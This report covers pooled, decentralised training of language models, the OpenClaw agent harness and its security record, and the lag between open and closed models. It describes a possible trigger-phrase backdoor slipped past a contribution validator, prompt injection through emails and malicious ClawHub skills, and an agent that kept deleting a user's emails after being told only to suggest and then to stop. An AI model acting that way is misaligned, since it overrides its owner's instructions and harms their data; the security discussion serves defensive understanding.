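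Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the machines could talk to each other much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into long periods of independent work with a short exchange after each one. A "worker" here may be one server or a whole cluster. Each round has four steps:

1. All *k* workers start with the same weights, *θ*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.
2. Each worker trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the text, without communicating. These inner steps are ordinary training: *θ*ᵢ ← InnerOpt(*θ*ᵢ, ∇*L*). The gradient ∇*L* shows how changing each weight would affect the prediction error, and InnerOpt is AdamW, a standard rule for turning gradients into adjustments.
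3. Each worker subtracts its final weights from its starting weights, and the workers average the differences: Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/*k*) Σ (*θ*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − *θ*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾).
4. An outer rule applies the average to the shared model: *θ*⁽ᵗ⁾ = OuterOpt(*θ*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, Δ⁽ᵗ⁾). The workers download the result and begin the next round.

If the outer rule only subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of the workers' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds, so changes in a consistent direction build up.

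They set *H* to 500, which cuts communication by a factor of 500. The trillion-token run in the table would need 240 exchanges instead of 120,000, and these would take 15 days over a home internet connection instead of 20 years.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same compute and an exchange after every step reached 15.30. One worker that made eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Giving the workers different kinds of text rather than similar kinds made little difference.

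The method gets less efficient as workers are added. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one worker to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. Folding@home's hypothetical hundred-day run would then equal only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, or 11 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

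DiLoCo also requires every worker to hold the whole model. Training a model with 10 billion weights takes roughly 160 GB of memory, because the computer has to store gradients and running totals as well as the weights. The best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 GB, so the first large pooled runs needed contributors with servers.

### INTELLECT-1 and its sponsors

In October 2024, the company Prime Intellect launched the INTELLECT-1 training run, which it called a step towards "open source AGI", and invited anyone to contribute computing power. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank 30 contributors in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. Some were companies, such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and many were individuals known only by online names. They donated time on servers with eight H100 chips each. Few hobbyists own such servers, so some of the individuals had probably rented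 theirs.

The run took 42 days and produced a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. It began with four servers and had 14 at its peak, on three continents. Each server trained independently for 100 steps at a time, which took 38 minutes, then rounded its adjustments to the model from 32 bits to 8 and exchanged them with the others. Together, the less frequent exchanges and the rounding reduced communication by a factor of 400.

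A typical exchange between servers took under two minutes when they were all in the United States and nearly eight minutes when they were spread around the world. In the worldwide setup, the servers spent 83% of their time computing. The run could continue when a server occasionally dropped out, but when four of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier saved copy.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, slightly above the 35.1% of Meta's smallest LLaMA, which was trained on the same number of tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible next sentence, it scored 72.3% against LLaMA's 78.2%. INTELLECT-1 therefore performed about as well as a somewhat smaller company model released 21 months earlier.

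### SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B

Larger models needed further compression. *SparseLoCo* is a method introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). It keeps DiLoCo's independent periods but has each worker send only its largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it in these steps:

- Worker *r* adds the changes it has not yet sent to its new ones: *m*ᵣ = *βe*ᵣ + Δᵣ. Here *e*ᵣ is the unsent remainder from earlier rounds, and *β* is 0.95, so old remainders gradually fade.
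- It divides *m*ᵣ into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each (ignoring the sign) and rounds them to 2 bits. The result is the message it sends.
- It subtracts the message from *m*ᵣ and saves the rest as the new *e*ᵣ. A small change that keeps pointing the same way will eventually grow large enough to send.

An uncompressed block takes up 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. The message uses 2 bits for each of the 64 values and 12 for its position in the block, so it takes up 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer. The workers also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged every update in full.

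The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication. Communication took up a much smaller share of the time than in INTELLECT-1's worldwide run, although the model was seven times as large.

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, let people join without its approval and paid them through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with tokens. At least 70 participants joined over the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each update, with a maximum of 20. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so they were closer to small data-centre operators than to Folding@home's volunteers. With 20 contributors on the minimum hardware, an update used just 160 chips.

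At one stage, fewer people took part than the team had planned for. Reaching the token target was going to take longer than expected, so the team had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps.

Lidin and colleagues tested the model alongside earlier pooled models and models trained in data centres. One of the pooled models, Consilience, was trained on Psyche, a network run by the company Nous Research. Unlike Covenant, Psyche admitted only approved participants to that run. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

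| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| Psyche Consilience | Pooled | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
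| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Because the prompts contained no worked examples, INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower than the one Prime Intellect reported. Consilience is four times the size of INTELLECT-1 but scored no better on MMLU than guessing among four answers.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B after training on little more than half as many tokens. This is good evidence that pooled training can work at that size, but it doesn't rule out some loss of quality from pooling. Covenant AI had access to newer datasets and finished the run on higher-quality text, including instructions and mathematics. Training on the same data in a data centre might have produced a better model.

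Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, 32 months before the Covenant report. *ImportAI 449* said such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

### Checking work from strangers

A network that pays strangers has to detect people who send useless adjustments to collect the money. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, in which a computer called a validator scores the submissions. The validator quickly checks whether each contributor is active and has the current version of the model. For some contributors, it also measures the model's error in predicting a small sample of text before and after applying their adjustments, which should reduce the error if they are useful.

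A contributor could pass that test by copying somebody else's adjustments, so the validator also compares how much the adjustments help on the contributor's assigned share of the data and on other text. Honest training should help most on the assigned share. If the adjustments help more on the other text, the contributor gets a negative score. The validator ranks contributors over many rounds because one small sample gives noisy results. It also scales submissions relative to their typical size, so that nobody can take over the model by sending enormous changes. On average, about 24 participants submitted work in each round, and about 17 had it accepted.

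Gauntlet, like Stockfish's Fishtest, can miss faults that don't affect the test results. An attacker could try to send adjustments that improve ordinary predictions but also teach the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, and a test on ordinary text might not reveal this.

The token payments also made Covenant AI dependent on Bittensor. In April 2026, a month after the report on the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor and lost access to its payment system. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised system. The token lost 15% of its value. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported Steeves's reply that he had no power to suspend the payments.

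### Pluralis and consumer graphics cards

The company Pluralis Research tried to include people without large servers by splitting the model among machines. In its Agora system, each machine holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to a machine that holds the next ones. Several machines keep copies of each part, so training can continue when one leaves.

The machines must send results between parts of the model and weights between copies of the same part. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that the results always fit into a much smaller set of numbers, which compressed them by a factor of 100. To keep the copies similar, the machines averaged 5% of the weights in the background every 20 steps, covering all of them every 400 steps.

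Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, was trained on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Contributors supplied 330 machines over that time, and 55% of the machines had an Nvidia gaming card, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. But half had more than 500 GB of main memory, far more than a home computer has, so many were probably rented servers.

Per unit of rated computing power, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a data-centre cluster in a comparable test. The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a shorter reference run on a reliable cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any from compression.

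Pluralis supplied much of the computing power itself. Only its machines ran the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for 30% of the pool's computing power at its busiest, and it ran four more machines in each of the five middle parts. In this run, Pluralis could presumably have assembled the whole model, because it had machines in every part and stored the saved copies, although it presents Agora as a system in which no single party ever has all the weights. Agora keeps the weights divided so that contributors can share in a model's earnings, which is a different goal from releasing the model for anyone to download.

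More people wanted to join than the system could use. Pluralis allowed about 60 contributors' machines at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those never got in. The last part of the model was the bottleneck, but Avraham and colleagues chose not to add machines there because more copies of that part would drift further apart and slow the learning.

Pluralis says its previous run used over 1,700 consumer-grade cards, but the run processed only 36.6 billion tokens. Its *What is Agora?* also lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026. That model was trained on 62.4 billion tokens as a test of new software, so it used less compute than Pluralis-8B.

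### INTELLECT-2 and the return to a single cluster

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate computers than pretraining. Much of the computing goes into generating answers, and each machine can do this with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large experiment of this kind, in which Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a network open to anyone. More than 800 machines took part, and Epoch AI reports that generating answers used four times as much compute as the training itself.

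INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model already trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. After Consilience, Nous Research likewise started from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the result as the company's first production model to get all of its later training on the Psyche network, using machines in data centres connected over the open internet. It nearly matched Nous Research's earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Both projects were again relying on a company's pretraining, as the chatbot makers of 2023 had.

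Prime Intellect then used a single cluster instead of pooled computers for INTELLECT-3, a larger fine-tuning and reinforcement learning run, probably for convenience. A single cluster has fast links, its machines rarely drop out and nobody needs to check for cheating, so a company that can afford one gains little from using strangers' computers.

### The distance to the frontier

The main pooled pretraining runs differ in who supplied the computers, but a company organised each one. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the earlier formula of six operations per parameter per token.

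| Run | Training compute | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Companies and individuals, as donors |
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Participants with large servers, paid in tokens |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | Outside contributors and Pluralis |

0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's claim to the largest run, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile. But a partnership with the world's largest mobile operator is poor evidence of what scattered computer owners can do, and it is hard to estimate the compute used from the model's size without the number of training tokens. In March 2026, 0G Labs began retraining the model in public and promised to release the weights.

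In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

The runs of 2026 fell behind that trend. If compute had grown 20-fold in the year after Consilience, a run would have used nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that. One year is too short to show that the trend has ended, but much of the earlier growth started from very small runs, which made large multiples easier to achieve.

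Epoch AI expected compression to allow much larger training runs, but it doubted that pooled projects would reach the frontier this decade, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough computers. It estimated that the world's AI computing was equivalent to 15.7 million H100 chips, and that the largest data centres each held less than 2% of it. The difficulty for pooled projects is persuading the owners of this computing to lend their share.

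Epoch AI used two existing networks to judge how many contributors a pooled project might attract. Folding@home, which relies on unpaid volunteers, once had enough computing power for a training run on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin, which pays people to run the computers that secure its currency, had attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for the frontier in 2025. The comparison suggests that a pooled project would need to pay contributors to reach the frontier, and it would need customers or investors to fund those payments, much as a laboratory does.

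Large companies can use the same methods. DeepMind invented DiLoCo, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how one developer could spread a training run across a dozen of its own sites. Making slow connections less of a problem therefore helps volunteers, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the large companies' lead.

### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, announced Project Tapestry, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Alliance Launches Open-Source AI Initiative Project Tapestry* (2026). Governments, universities and companies, rather than hobbyists, would train a shared model on their own computers. Each would keep its data to itself and share only what the model had learned from it. DiLoCo's results with different kinds of text suggest this is technically possible.

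Yann LeCun, the coalition's chief science adviser, argues in the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* that open weights do not let people take part in pretraining, because a few companies still choose the data and the design. The same criticism applies to most pooled runs so far. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis used other people's computers but planned the training themselves. Tapestry is closer to BigScience, whose working groups made many of the decisions about BLOOM.

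The coalition held a founding workshop in Paris in May 2026 and was looking for national computing centres as well as researchers and engineers. The AI Alliance later announced that BharatGen, an Indian AI company, would help lead the work on distributed training. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the coalition plans to start by choosing an existing open-weight model and improving it together, so even this effort will initially depend on somebody else's pretraining.

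## OpenClaw: a personal project that spread faster than company agents

Pooled training is slow because every new model needs so much computing. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, avoided training a model by writing software that lets existing company models act on a user's behalf. He started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. Less than three months later it had 600 contributors, and OpenAI hired him. Development was fast but not especially careful, and researchers found serious security faults in the software.

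### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The user gives it a goal, and the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, performs the action and passes back the result. The model then chooses the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished.

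OpenClaw is a harness that runs on the user's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026), users send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it connects to outside models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The model can read and change files, run commands, control a web browser and work in any accounts the user has connected. OpenClaw can also start tasks on a schedule. Users extend it with "skills", packages of written instructions and sometimes small programs, which people share in a public store called ClawHub.

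Willison (2026) gives two early examples in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. One agent bought its owner a car after negotiating with several dealers by email. Another received a voice message, converted the recording to a different format, found a key for OpenAI's services and used it to get a transcript. An assistant that can find and use its owner's credentials is very useful, but dangerous if somebody else manages to direct it.

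### How OpenClaw grew

Steinberger could afford an unpaid project because he had sold his software company for around €100 million in 2021, according to Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026). Willison (2026) traced OpenClaw's names through its code history, which begins on 24 November 2025 with a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Steinberger later called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

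Help Net Security reports that he "vibe coded" OpenClaw, meaning he described what he wanted and let an AI model write the code.

Few people noticed the project until late January. Its growth after that is visible on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, where users star projects to bookmark them and each recorded change to the code is called a commit.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Commits |
|---|---|---|
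| 30 January | 114,000 | – |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 10,000 |
| 26 August | 388,000 | More than 80,000 |

The August figures come from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), which calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure interest rather than use. By the summer, the project counted 4.5 million new installations a week, but one person can create many. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish review of OpenClaw's first year, describes one user going through multiple agents.

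OpenClaw's August release had 933 contributors, 569 of them contributing for the first time, according to the project's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*. That is nearly as many as the thousand volunteers Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 would help build Aicore. Unlike Aicore, OpenClaw already worked, so people could use it before deciding to improve it, as Raymond had recommended.

Many contributors also used AI, and some of them had never worked as programmers. A few people ran automated systems that submitted hundreds of proposed changes at once. Others copied existing proposals to build a record of accepted work, which the maintainers had treated as a sign of trustworthiness. The maintainers responded by asking for screenshots, tests and transcripts of contributors' conversations with their agents, and they used AI to help review the code. They published 106 releases in 230 days.

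### OpenAI and the foundation

In mid-February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. He wrote that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building a company and wanted access to the latest models and research. Steinberger was already rich, so his move counts against Goertzel's argument that large companies can't buy rich developers, although OpenClaw's code remained open to everyone.

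Volunteers had trouble keeping up with the project's demands, as Osawa and Drew reported in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*. By the summer, the OpenClaw Foundation, an American nonprofit, had hired ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* names the University of Michigan as the foundation's largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. The Chinese company Tencent also assigned full-time maintainers to the project. OpenClaw had a small paid team within about eight months, while EleutherAI took two and a half years. Volunteer maintainers and thousands of outside contributors continued to work alongside the paid staff.

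The foundation is legally independent, but Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI. OpenAI has promised to keep the project open.

### Similar products from the labs

OpenClaw was not the first agent. Xataka points out that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already existed, though people had to pay for them. OpenClaw was free, ran around the clock on the owner's machine and was reachable from a chat app. Companies added these features over the following months:

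| Date in 2026 | Product | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Remote control for Claude Code | Users could direct an agent on their computer from a phone, but had to approve each new action |
| 25 February | Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Cowork | Tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open |
| September | Meta's Muse agent | A personal agent in a phone app |
| 29 September | OpenAI's Dots | Agents that work around the clock on OpenAI's computers and connect to more than 4,000 apps |

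In this case, unlike the earlier ones, the companies lagged behind the open-source project. Steinberger first labelled his program a personal AI assistant on 19 December 2025. Anthropic offered part of what it did about two months later, and OpenAI launched Dots after a little over nine months. Steinberger worked at OpenAI for the last seven of those months.

The dates exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the companies were building for a wider public. Users had to struggle with typed commands to install OpenClaw, and Steinberger wanted his next agent to be one that "even my mum can use". Meta's Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. That is fewer than OpenClaw's new installations each week, though downloads and installations are different measures.

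### Security faults and how fast the project fixed them

Outsiders reported faults at a rate that few volunteer projects could have handled. OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, by Steinberger, counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers confirmed and published 535 of them, nearly five a day, and rejected 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature.

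The study *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 180 confirmed security issues from GitHub and 162 user posts. It matched them to 521 instances of known types of software weakness, in 59 classes. One issue can match several types, so there may be fewer than 521 separate flaws. But the range of classes supports the study's conclusion that no single fix would make OpenClaw safe.

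Frequent releases let the maintainers distribute fixes quickly. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026), a public record of one serious flaw, lists 2026.3.31 as the first fixed version and 28 April as the publication date, so users had about four weeks to update before the flaw became widely known. These dates do not show how long the flaw had existed.

Fixes to the code could not protect people who had set up the program badly. Xataka reports that at one point strangers could reach 42,000 installations over the internet. Their owners had to update or correct them themselves.

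ClawHub needed a different response, because the harmful code came from people who published skills there. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, describes two audits:

- The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills. Xataka gives the number examined as 2,857, which makes the share 12%.
- The ToxicSkills study found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%.

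The audits probably used different definitions of malicious, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the whole store. By 18 February the project had arranged for VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that detects harmful software, to help check skills. But in about a month that spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, around 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged.

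Some failures came from the model rather than the code. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of an email as text, so it may obey a command that a stranger has hidden in the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence against it. A model can also lose track of a genuine instruction. Willison quotes a user, Summer Yue, who told her agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act. Her inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer.

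Reliability also suffered in late April, when several releases slowed the program down or left installations stuck, and many users went back to older versions. In OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week* (2026), Steinberger apologised and said he had underestimated the work of moving optional features out of the main program, which he was doing partly for security. He added that too much of the releasing, reviewing and support still depended on him. The team later spent nearly seven weeks on version 2.0 so that it could test the upgrade properly.

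### Holding back or releasing early

Vindobona suggests that the danger of giving an AI such wide access was probably why Google and other large companies had hesitated to release similar tools. This is a guess about their motives, but the later products are consistent with it. Dots run on a separate computer unless the user connects their own, and they sign in to websites without showing the passwords to the model. When they look for useful work without an assigned task, they can read but cannot send messages or change anything.

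Companies also have more to lose. If a company's agent deletes a customer's inbox, the customer can complain to a regulator or sue. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, so its users mostly bear such losses themselves. Steinberger admitted that he had at first put trust ahead of security, and a cautious company would have struggled to justify that choice.

Steinberger replies that openness made OpenClaw safer sooner. Thousands of people tried it in ways he had not planned for, and companies that wanted to use it, including Nvidia and Tencent, helped secure it. He says the number of new reports had fallen significantly by the end of April as the team strengthened the program. That may be partly because fewer people were looking. Public interest had peaked in March, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*.

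The 535 confirmed reports are good evidence that public use uncovers faults quickly. They are also evidence that Steinberger released the program with many faults. Paid testers could have found some of them before anyone connected a real inbox. Raymond's argument about many eyes also depends on somebody having time to check the reports. More than half of all the reports submitted were invalid, and sorting them took time away from repairs.

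Researchers and Steinberger disagree about how much of the danger comes from OpenClaw's design. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused some serious failures. Steinberger objected that they had switched off protections and given the agents broad access without a sandbox, a barrier between an agent and the rest of the computer. He is right that this setup exaggerates the risk for a careful owner. But version 2.0 did not turn the sandbox on by default, so many ordinary owners probably lacked that protection too. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained about tighter restrictions.

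Openness also let anyone who disliked these choices build an alternative. By 21 February a smaller open program, NanoClaw, ran every agent inside a sealed-off part of the computer by default. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was wary of running OpenClaw, liked that NanoClaw's core was only about 4,000 lines long, which made it practical to check.

### Dependence on company models

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. Users could choose any model, but the installation guide strongly recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, partly because that model was better at resisting prompt injection. The project therefore relied on a company's training for some of its safety as well as its intelligence.

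OpenClaw is free, but most users have to pay a company to run the model. Xataka reports that Anthropic once barred people from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, although the setup for version 2.0 accepts them. Users can avoid relying on a company's service by running an open-weight model themselves, but the hardware is expensive, and companies trained most of those models too.

The developers depend on companies in the same way. OpenAI gives the project free use of its models and a tool for finding security flaws. TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026) reports his estimate that he used $10 million worth of tokens in one month at OpenAI. Goertzel had asked for half as much to pay 33 people for a year. Steinberger's figure covers his work for OpenAI, not OpenClaw's budget, but few volunteers could use AI on that scale without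 a sponsor.

Steinberger connected a chat app to a model that was already intelligent, so, unlike Goertzel, he had something useful almost immediately. OpenClaw's speed is strong evidence that one person can quickly build an application on a company's model, but very weak evidence that volunteers could quickly train such a model.

### OpenClaw in late 2026

Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, was aimed at businesses as well as individuals. It lets several people work with the same agent and adds role-based permissions, approval rules and records of agents' actions. By then the competition was much stronger. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* observed that the abilities that had made OpenClaw famous were now everywhere.

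Some competing agents use OpenClaw's code. Microsoft built its Scout agents with it, and Xiaomi and LG based their own assistants on it. The foundation has also continued to develop OpenClaw, publishing another release on 10 November that handles tasks more reliably and has more secure connections, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026).

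## Open models from paid teams: how many months behind

The strongest open-weight models available to OpenClaw's users now come mostly from well-funded Chinese companies. In most 2026 measurements, they are three to seven months behind the best closed models. The nonprofits and public institutes that publish their training data as well as their weights are further behind.

### Counting the months

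The lag of an open model is a difference between two dates:

lag = *D* − *T*

An open model's lag is the time between the first day any closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag using the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 when it came out in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in early March, so GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months.

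Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model that June, had 60 points, nine more than GLM-5.2. Nobody could convert that gap into months until an open model also scored 60, because a lag can be measured only for scores that open models have already reached. Past lags therefore do not show how long the next level will take.

The result also depends on when the gap is measured. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When its weights became public on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, led it by 368 points to 337 on the index that Raschka used.

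Companies often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. The research firm RedMonk found that Chinese developers usually published the weights 10 to 14 days later and American ones often more than 100 days later, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Counting from the announcement would therefore give a shorter lag, especially for American models.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

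In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months for that year.

For each day between 1 January and 28 May, Epoch AI's researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for chance, they redrew the test scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these repeats, they counted it as having caught up. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when the researchers required a higher score outright.

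The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skill at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes its two tests. The first had 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The second required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was seven months behind on that test.

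AISI gave the second result less weight because it rested on fewer scenarios. A model could also fail because it lost track of a long plan, even if it had the technical skill. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

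Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap using data from METR. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours by September 2026, and Mozilla estimated that open models reached the same length about 4.4 months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

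*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, splits the history of open and closed models into three eras because old tests become too easy to separate new models. For each era, it measures how long open developers took to match a leading closed model on the tests people cared about then. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its lead until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, kept its lead for 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

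Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. That trend is based on only three eras, and the catch-up time depends on which model is chosen as the start of an era. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, the catch-up time is six months.

| Source | Date | Scores compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Index of many tests, 2023–2025 | 3 months on average |
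| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same index, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| The Decoder, on AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack tests | 4 and 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Programming, research and other agent tasks | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
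| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

### Why the results differ

Assessments of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, differ widely. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought it was at least four months behind and most likely six, because he expected it to do worse in practical work than on tests. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

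Such differences arise partly because developers can prepare for a test. Public questions may end up in the training data by accident, or a developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Across 17 tests in 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

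Two problems with the private results would make open models look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and some of these hosts run the models slightly wrong. Closed companies have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests.

The lag also varies by subject. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, the lag is about seven months for reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months for cyberattacks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that an average can completely hide a very poor result on one test. He expected open models to stay closest in programming, because they have plenty of public code to learn from and a computer can check the answers.

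Most measurements also assume that somebody else runs the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. People who want to keep their data on their own machine therefore face a lag longer than 4.4 months. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

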